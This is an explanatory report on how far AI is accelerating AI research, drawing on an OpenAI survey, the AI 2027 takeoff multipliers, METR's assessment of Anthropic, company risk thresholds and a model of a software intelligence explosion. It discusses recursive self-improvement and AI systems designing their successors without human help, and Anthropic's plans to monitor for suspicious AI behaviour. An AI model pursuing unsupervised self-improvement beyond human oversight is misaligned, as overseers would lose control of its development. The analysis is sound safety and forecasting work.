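In a survey published in November 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. If the researchers are right, a team with agents and 70 chips does as well as a team with 100 chips and no agents, so it gets about 1.4 times as much from each chip. By Greenblatt's formula, having those agents with all 100 chips would speed up research by a factor of about 1.2.

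In answer to a separate question, the median researcher said they would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff. That corresponds to a parallel labor speedup of 1.7, which also gives a research speedup of about 1.2 if λ is 0.7. The two answers agree surprisingly well, though both are guesses about a hypothetical exchange. Three months may also be too short for a team to feel the full loss of staff or chips.

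So far, AI has not led OpenAI's researchers to run fewer experiments. Help Net Security reports that the number per researcher reached a record in August 2026, while agent use and the supply of compute were both growing. Running the agents also takes chips, which offsets part of any saving on experiments. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, enough to rent 50 chips for 24 hours at $2 an hour each.

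Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Companies also have stronger, unreleased models. METR saw results from three of these at Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause of the company's faster progress. thezvi notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

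Skill can therefore replace some compute. The clearest example is Fable 5's threefold saving in compute over Opus 4.8. But that compares one AI with another, and Opus 4.8 had used far more compute than people for the same gain. For researchers working with AI, the survey suggests a saving of about 1.4-fold. A two- or threefold saving seems plausible for work with short experiments and a clear score. A tenfold saving would require AI to choose and interpret experiments far better than skilled people do, and no public test comes close to showing that.

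## Forecasts of faster AI progress and the record at Anthropic

Tests on single research tasks don't show how much faster a whole company improves its models with AI's help. Forecasters tried to estimate this before anyone could measure it, and in late 2026 METR published an assessment based on internal data from Anthropic. The forecasts can now be compared with that assessment, but only roughly.

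### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated a "progress multiplier" for each of four stages in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. The multiplier is a research speedup. If it is 5, one week of work on algorithms with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, given the same compute. The dates below are medians and assume that the first stage arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

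| Stage | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human programmer but faster and more cheaply | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher, faster and more cheaply | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 |
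| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The intervals between these dates are short because of the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people without AI's help would need about four years to get from the first stage to the second, if the first system did not already qualify as the second. With a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25, this step takes about 0.3 years. The next step would take people 19 years without AI's help, and it also shrinks to about 0.3 years.

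The standard for a superhuman coder is demanding. A company with such a system could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding as a whole would then go about 100 times faster.

### A reply to Amdahl's law

By Amdahl's law, even this would only double the pace of research if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. The pace would increase fivefold only if coding used to take 81 percent.

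Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that running experiments, analyzing them and deciding what to do next would become the bottlenecks. Their reply is that a company with almost unlimited programming labor would also use its chips better. They put a range on each effect:

| Effect | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer wasted runs | 1.2 to 2 |
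| Experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies of one AI share | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these give 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

The largest effect comes from giving all the chips to the best team. Suppose five teams each have a fifth of a company's chips. If the company gave all the chips to its best team today, that team might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could run one experiment right after another and go about five times faster.

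But the other four teams would have no chips in the meantime. If all five projects were equally valuable, taking turns would produce no more results than working side by side, so the gain depends on some projects being worth much more than others. A single run also doesn't go five times faster with five times as many chips.

The next three effects are ways to learn more from the same compute, and the middles of their ranges multiply to about 3.1. In late 2026, OpenAI's researchers estimated that their agents gave a compute saving of about 1.4-fold. The two numbers don't conflict, because those agents fall well short of a superhuman coder, but the forecast needs a much larger saving than anyone has reported.

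### From 5 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried the same approach on the superhuman AI researcher. The separate effects multiplied to 417, which they rejected as too high, and they acknowledged that this casts some doubt on the approach. Similarly, the estimates that Forethought's five interviewees gave for separate effects multiply to about 14, while their direct answers average about 5.

The multiplier of 25 comes from two other calculations. One begins with informal polls about how much slower research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer among six AI safety researchers was 0.6 times normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for leading AI companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they experience, so research goes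 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times faster, compared with 6.5 under Greenblatt's rule.

They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best human, and by a factor between about 0.3 and 0.95 because copies of one AI lack variety. The result was 26, with a 90 percent range of 8 to 139.

The other calculation starts from the average answer in the Forethought interviews, which was about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question was about AI progress as a whole, and about half of that progress comes from larger training runs. They then multiplied by 2.5 for skill, as before, and got 24.

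The agreement between 26 and 24 is only partly reassuring, because both results include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from the survey Davidson also cites, of eight researchers who are all friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland. If the eight overestimated the value of skill, both results are too high by the same proportion.

The last two multipliers are even less certain. The 250 extrapolates the same survey data to researchers far better than any human, and the 2,000 assumes that the pattern continues with a further gain in ability. Both assume that choosing experiments well could eventually yield a thousandfold gain or more. That is possible, but nobody has observed researchers this capable, and the forecast includes a warning that it relies substantially on intuition.

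### Greenblatt's estimate in April 2026

A year later there was AI at Anthropic whose effect people could try to estimate directly. Greenblatt worked out what the company's reported fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview would mean if it were a serial labor speedup. His calculation in Redwood Research's essay has two steps:

1. With experiment compute unchanged, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times faster.
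2. With algorithms accounting for two thirds of progress, AI progress goes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times faster.

With his own guess of 1.55, the same two steps give a research speedup of 1.27 and an AI progress speedup of 1.18. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put their speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The estimated speedup of AI progress depends heavily on the exponent. A true fourfold speedup of labor makes progress only 1.3 times as fast with the lowest exponent he found plausible, 0.3, and 2.1 times as fast with the highest, 0.7.

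Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the fourfold figure, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and compute, staff numbers, records of code, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work,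 though AI companies give it free access to their models.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

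The result also depends on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The record of released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old pace before and after it, as thezvi points out. The three unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely.

METR considered more than the index. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Some disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

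### Compute, experiments and AI's share

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs got larger, but they had also been growing before October 2025. METR concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and its subjective estimate was about 80 percent. In late 2025, other causes probably played a large part.

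One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. Rodriguez reports that another described colleagues giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked, and said this had led to very promising directions. For ideas like these, labor had been scarcer than chips. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI, and one person thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

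AI mostly assisted people rather than doing research alone, though this was changing. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures that early in the year Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data for the next twelve months. This is evidence against the low ceilings that some economists' estimates imply, but it is hard to weigh without the analysis that Anthropic removed. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

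Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research, but found it hard to say exactly how much.

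The company's own estimates had been rising. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR's calculation for one of the main indicators came to 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from its next models.

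### Doubts about the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord read the index differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for this, Ord found that Anthropic's progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His reading is consistent with METR's finding on compute, because training compute can grow at its usual rate over several years and still increase in large steps. A step early in the period makes the line after it look steeper.

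Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was only the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, and it regrets that readers have to rely so heavily on its judgment.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high, and Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

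The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, but they left open how much came from AI. Naam cites their analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR had internal data on compute and staff that Imas and Garicano lacked, but its figure of 80 percent is still a judgment.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had also sped up before on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore steepen the trend about as much as METR observed, even if AI does no more of the research.

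These objections make the 1.9 estimate uncertain, but most of them suggest a smaller acceleration rather than none. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

### Twelve times the labor or three

In October, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about 12 in polls taken by emoji vote on Slack, the company's messaging system. Greenblatt's formula makes it possible to compare their answer with the index.

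If the serial labor speedup is 12, research should go 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast. With two thirds of AI progress coming from algorithms, overall progress should be 2.9 times as fast.

The observed figure is lower. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times as fast. If that is taken as the research speedup, labor is about 2.7 times as fast. But the index also reflects larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than the index did. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, research is 2.1 times as fast and labor 3.8 times as fast.

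The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, crediting 80 percent of each increase to AI and using an exponent of 0.55.

| Progress compared with the earlier pace | Labor speedup if algorithms are all of progress | If two thirds | If half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
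| 3 (METR's high figure) | 5.7 | 9.3 | 14 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on Greenblatt's rule holding at Anthropic and on a given rise in the index always representing the same amount of progress. Their baseline is also a period when staff already had some help from AI, while the polls use a baseline of no AI help. If AI had already made labor 1.2 times as fast in that period, 3.8 would become about 4.5.

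Still, a twelvefold speedup fits only near the high end of METR's range, and Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 only near the low end. Even Ord's reading implies somewhat more than 1.55 unless algorithms account for nearly all progress.

A research speedup of 2.1 is less than half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for a superhuman coder in AI 2027. It has still come early, since, as Rodriguez notes, their scenario doesn't reach a similar speedup until early 2027.

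### Cotra's case for ten

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the polls may be about right. In the 2023 dialogue, she doubted that AI able to do an engineer's job would at first speed up research tenfold. She estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's researchers probably now work as if everything they did went about ten times faster.

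She begins with a doubling of AI progress, which would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain. She then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

Her last step raises the estimate to about 10. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and AI companies used to make up for this by adding staff and chips every year. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast, while its staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more labor to keep up the new pace.

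This last correction can be large. Suppose the usual growth in staff and chips multiplies a company's research effort by 2.4 a year, just enough to keep progress steady. If AI has brought the company half a year ahead in algorithms, it needs another half-year's growth in effort, a factor of 1.5. AI has to supply that increase through labor alone, which under Greenblatt's rule takes 2.2 times as much labor. The 3.8 from the table then becomes about 8, or about 19 if the company is a full year ahead.

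So the correction could be as large as the gap between the index and the polls, or larger. But it assumes that discoveries get harder at the same rate as before, and METR reported no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. If METR is right, the correction is smaller and the labor speedup is closer to 4 than to 10. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

### Other reasons for the gap

Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and an emoji vote doesn't let them explain what they mean by "12 times". In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

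People may also be reporting speed instead of value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain in speed was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the gain in value. If the answers at Anthropic are inflated by the same ratio, the reported factor of 12 falls to between 6 and 8. Cadillac tasks would lower the estimate further.

Alternatively, the polls could be accurate, and compute and experiment time could limit research more than Greenblatt assumes. If twelve times the labor made research only 2.1 times faster, the exponent on labor would be about 0.3, the bottom of his range. In the CES formula with equal weights, ρ would be about −0.75, and unlimited labor could make research at most 2.5 times faster. Anthropic would already be near that maximum, which is hard to reconcile with METR's failure to find a bottleneck in the year ahead.

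The index may also miss or exaggerate progress. METR notes that mathematics scores haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Some tests may have become too easy to register the change, a problem METR's evaluators had too. In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

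Naam, by contrast, argues that benchmarks make AI look far more useful for research than it is. A common measure of AI's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI completes at a given success rate. Naam estimates from company data that the time horizon for real research work, at 80 percent success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability indexes are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

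This gap alone doesn't affect METR's result. If real tasks were always 33 times harder for AI than benchmark tasks, progress on both would still speed up by the same factor. But Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, AI's usefulness in research has grown less than its benchmark scores, and both the doubling and the labor speedup calculated from it are too high for open-ended work.

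Part of the gap may be a matter of timing. The index covers a whole year, and most of the models in it came from research that people did with weaker AI than they had in October. Staff estimates rose quickly over that period:

| AI in use | Productivity gain that staff reported | Research speedup this predicts | AI progress speedup this predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
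| Claude Mythos 5, a few months before October | 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The staff gave their fourfold estimate in March, close to the middle of the year that METR measured, and it predicts almost exactly the 1.7 credited to AI. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter predicts 1.4, and Greenblatt's 1.55 predicts 1.2. The match with the staff's estimate may be a coincidence, because METR's 80 percent figure applies to October and AI's share was smaller earlier in the year. Still, it suggests that the March answers were less inflated than Greenblatt thought.

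If timing explains most of the gap, the models that Anthropic trains with its current AI should improve nearly three times as fast as its models did before October 2025. If the polls are mostly inflated, the pace should stay much closer to double the earlier pace. METR saw some signs that growth had recently sped up further, and McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving.

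## Whether a tenfold speedup is a mild or a large change

Whether a tenfold speedup is mild or large depends on what goes faster, how long it lasts and what people compare it with. If software engineers everywhere became ten times as productive, the world might end up about 5 percent richer, less than it gains in two ordinary years of growth. But companies would finish a year of tenfold faster AI progress with models that would otherwise have taken them nine more years.

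### The effect on the economy

A sector's share of output is the share of all spending that goes to what it produces. If people keep spending the same share of their income on a sector as it becomes more productive, then:

increase in total output = (increase in the sector's productivity)^(the sector's share)

Suppose software engineering makes up 2 percent of the economy. A tenfold gain in its productivity multiplies total output by 10^0.02, an increase of about 4.7 percent. People get ten times as much software for the same money, but no more housing, food or medical care. The gain also comes only once. If it were spread over five years, annual growth would be a little under one percentage point higher during those years and then return to its old rate.

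The 2 percent share is only an illustration. A share of 1 percent would give a gain of 2.3 percent, and a share of 5 percent would give a gain of 12 percent.

The gain also depends on whether people want ten times as much software. A constant share of spending on software corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between software and everything else. The formula used earlier for code and other work gives a gain of 1.8 percent if σ is 0, 2.8 percent if it is 0.5, and 18 percent if it is 2. Evidence from the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied suggests the lower values are closer, since developers published more new apps but total use of new apps didn't rise.

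Machine-learning research is a far smaller part of the economy. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Ten companies that each spent that much a year on research would together account for less than 0.1 percent of world output, and making them ten times as productive would directly add less than 0.2 percent. Any large effect has to come from using the better models in other kinds of work.

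That could be a great deal. According to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic told investors that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, or roughly a third of world output. Anthropic has a reason to make its market look big, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the value of software engineering work.

| What becomes ten times as productive | Assumed share of output | Increase in total output |
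|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Software engineering | 2% | 4.7% |
| All knowledge work | 33% | 115% |

### The industrial revolution as a standard

People who call AI transformative often have the industrial revolution in mind. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy proposed using the word for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra made this definition easier to measure in a 2020 report on AI timelines. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, Cotra called AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now, or by 20 to 30 percent a year.

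A tenfold gain in software engineering falls far short of Cotra's standard. To raise total output by 20 percent on its own, a sector with a 2 percent share would have to become about 9,000 times as productive, and then repeat that gain the next year. Productivity in knowledge work as a whole would have to rise by 73 percent a year, so a tenfold gain there could meet the standard for only a little over four years.

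Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires the change to actually happen. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI wherever it would be profitable, so under it a system could count as transformative years before it had much effect on the economy.

### How quickly people and organizations change

That period could be long. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities.

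A hospital that wants AI to schedule its operations has to connect the AI to its patient records, test it, train the staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If AI companies take one year to develop the necessary ability and the hospital takes four years to put it to use, the whole process takes five years. With AI progress ten times faster, it would still take 4.1 years, which is only about 1.2 times faster overall.

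The evidence on adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week. But across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10 percent of people used it. These figures also measure only use, and using a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing an institution such as a hospital around one.

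Anthropic's accounts also support both sides. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it took in another $16.9 billion in the third quarter. Few companies of that size have grown this fast. Yet four such quarters would equal only about 0.06 percent of world output. Cabot Wealth, which writes for investors, reviewed the customers Anthropic chose to describe in its prospectus and found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but disappointing elsewhere. A company would normally pick its best examples, so the weak ones are some evidence that other industries are slower to benefit.

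Better AI could also shorten the four years. A system that learned the hospital's software by itself and explained its decisions well enough to satisfy the surgeons would need less preparation. People would still need time to trust it, and regulators would still need time to approve it.

Slow adoption in the rest of the economy does little to hold back AI research. An AI company can give a new model to its researchers the day training ends, and many of them are eager to use it. Models could therefore improve very quickly while the economy changed little.

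### What AI companies treat as serious

Two AI companies have specified in writing how much faster AI would have to improve before they treated the speedup as serious, and both chose figures well below tenfold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

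- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

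Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of 27. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, or a research speedup of 3. It would take a serial labor speedup of about 7 by Greenblatt's rule.

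Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. Under the rule, this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 and AI progress by a factor of 1.3. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, until Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One such assistant per researcher gives a parallel labor speedup of about 2. The higher threshold, "Critical", requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a speedup, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in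 2024.

The table compares these with a threefold acceleration that METR asked forecasters about and with a tenfold one. The years gained are the AI progress made at the faster pace minus the progress that would have happened anyway. The last column uses Greenblatt's rule, with algorithms accounting for two thirds of progress.

| Standard | AI progress speedup | How long it lasts | Years gained | Serial labor speedup needed |
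|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 1 year | 1 | 5 |
| The forecasters' question | 3 | 2 years | 4 | 12 |
| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold (2025) | 5 | several months | 1.3 in four months | 34 |
| A decade of progress in a year | 10 | 1 year | 9 | 130 |

The baselines differ, and the last two labor figures are outside the range for which Greenblatt proposed the rule. But a true tenfold speedup of research labor would meet Anthropic's threshold, fall slightly short of the forecasters' threefold acceleration, and fall far short of the other two.

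### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed over the preceding two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

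The day before the announcement, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. This assessment is compatible with the announcement, because the announcement relied on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when people developed the models, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

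Others had already been debating whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. METR had found it plausible that the July models had crossed it, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they hadn't. Cotra's reading of METR's later assessment, which thezvi quotes, was that Anthropic had crossed it.

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

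The same month, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. He said a delay of that length was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

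A delay matters more when progress is faster. In six weeks, a company makes almost three months' worth of progress at double the old pace and almost 14 months' worth at ten times the old pace. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, which a company going ten times faster could cover in 18 to 37 days. If only one company had such a speedup, its lead over the others would grow by nine months every month.

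### What the progress would look like

Rodriguez uses Claude to illustrate two years of progress at the old pace. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo or search the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace is right, Anthropic made roughly as much progress again in the following year.

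Davidson and Houlden (2025) note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A decade of progress in a year would be considerably more than both steps together.

It would also start from a higher level. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress, could provide 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each running four times as fast and significantly more capable. If the AI can already do the work of a top researcher, that improvement would make it far better than any human.

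### A threefold acceleration and its effects

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a large acceleration was and how it would affect society. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events of all kinds.

Specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought better post-training was the most likely source of such an acceleration, and that a much faster buildup of chips was unlikely.

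METR then asked what they would think if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the specialists' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. The specialists reacted more to another hypothetical, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the specialists considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

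The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Their estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 36 on whether such events would follow, compared with 2.5 on whether AI progress would speed up.

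Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The specialists mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on that, and thought technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention would prevent the extreme events.

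The percentages aren't precise because there were only 18 participants, and METR points out that the specialists don't represent AI experts in general. The forecasts date from August 2025, before most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Still, the superforecasters' answers show that someone can accept a tenfold speedup in AI progress for the sake of argument and expect fairly mild effects on the world.

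### Whether a speedup feeds on itself

A single speedup has a limited effect, but faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. In the extreme case, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, which works against this feedback.

Davidson and Houlden built a simple model of these two effects. As in Forethought's interviews, AI has replaced each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, but here the number of chips stays the same. Software again means algorithms and data, and it doubles when improvements to them are worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

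With the middle values of their estimates, the model works like this:

1. Software doubles, so the company has the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers.
2. The additional researchers make research 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. The gain is well short of double because the researchers share the same chips and get in one another's way.
3. The remaining improvements are harder to find, which makes research slower by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19.
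4. On balance, research is slightly faster, and the next doubling takes about 3 percent less time.

Davidson and Houlden express the balance between the two effects as r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research labor put into it doubles. In the example, r is 0.3 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2. If r is above 1, the gain from more labor outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. Progress slows down if r is below 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady rate if r is exactly 1.

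The middle estimate for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much the value of r matters. It uses Davidson and Houlden's assumptions that software doubled every three months before full automation, and that full automation initially makes this eight times faster. For simplicity, it also assumes that r stays constant.

| r | Change in the time each doubling takes | Time for software to improve a thousandfold | Pace after that, compared with before automation |
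|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 22 months | 0.35 times |
| 1 | none | 3.8 months | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3.2 months | 11 times |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.1 months | 36 times |

At the pace of research before automation, a thousandfold improvement would have taken 30 months. If r is 0.4, the company achieves it only eight months sooner, and by then its research is progressing more slowly than before automation.

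### Where the estimate of r comes from

The best data come from computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this figure step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
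| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements continue to run out until 2030 | 1.2 |

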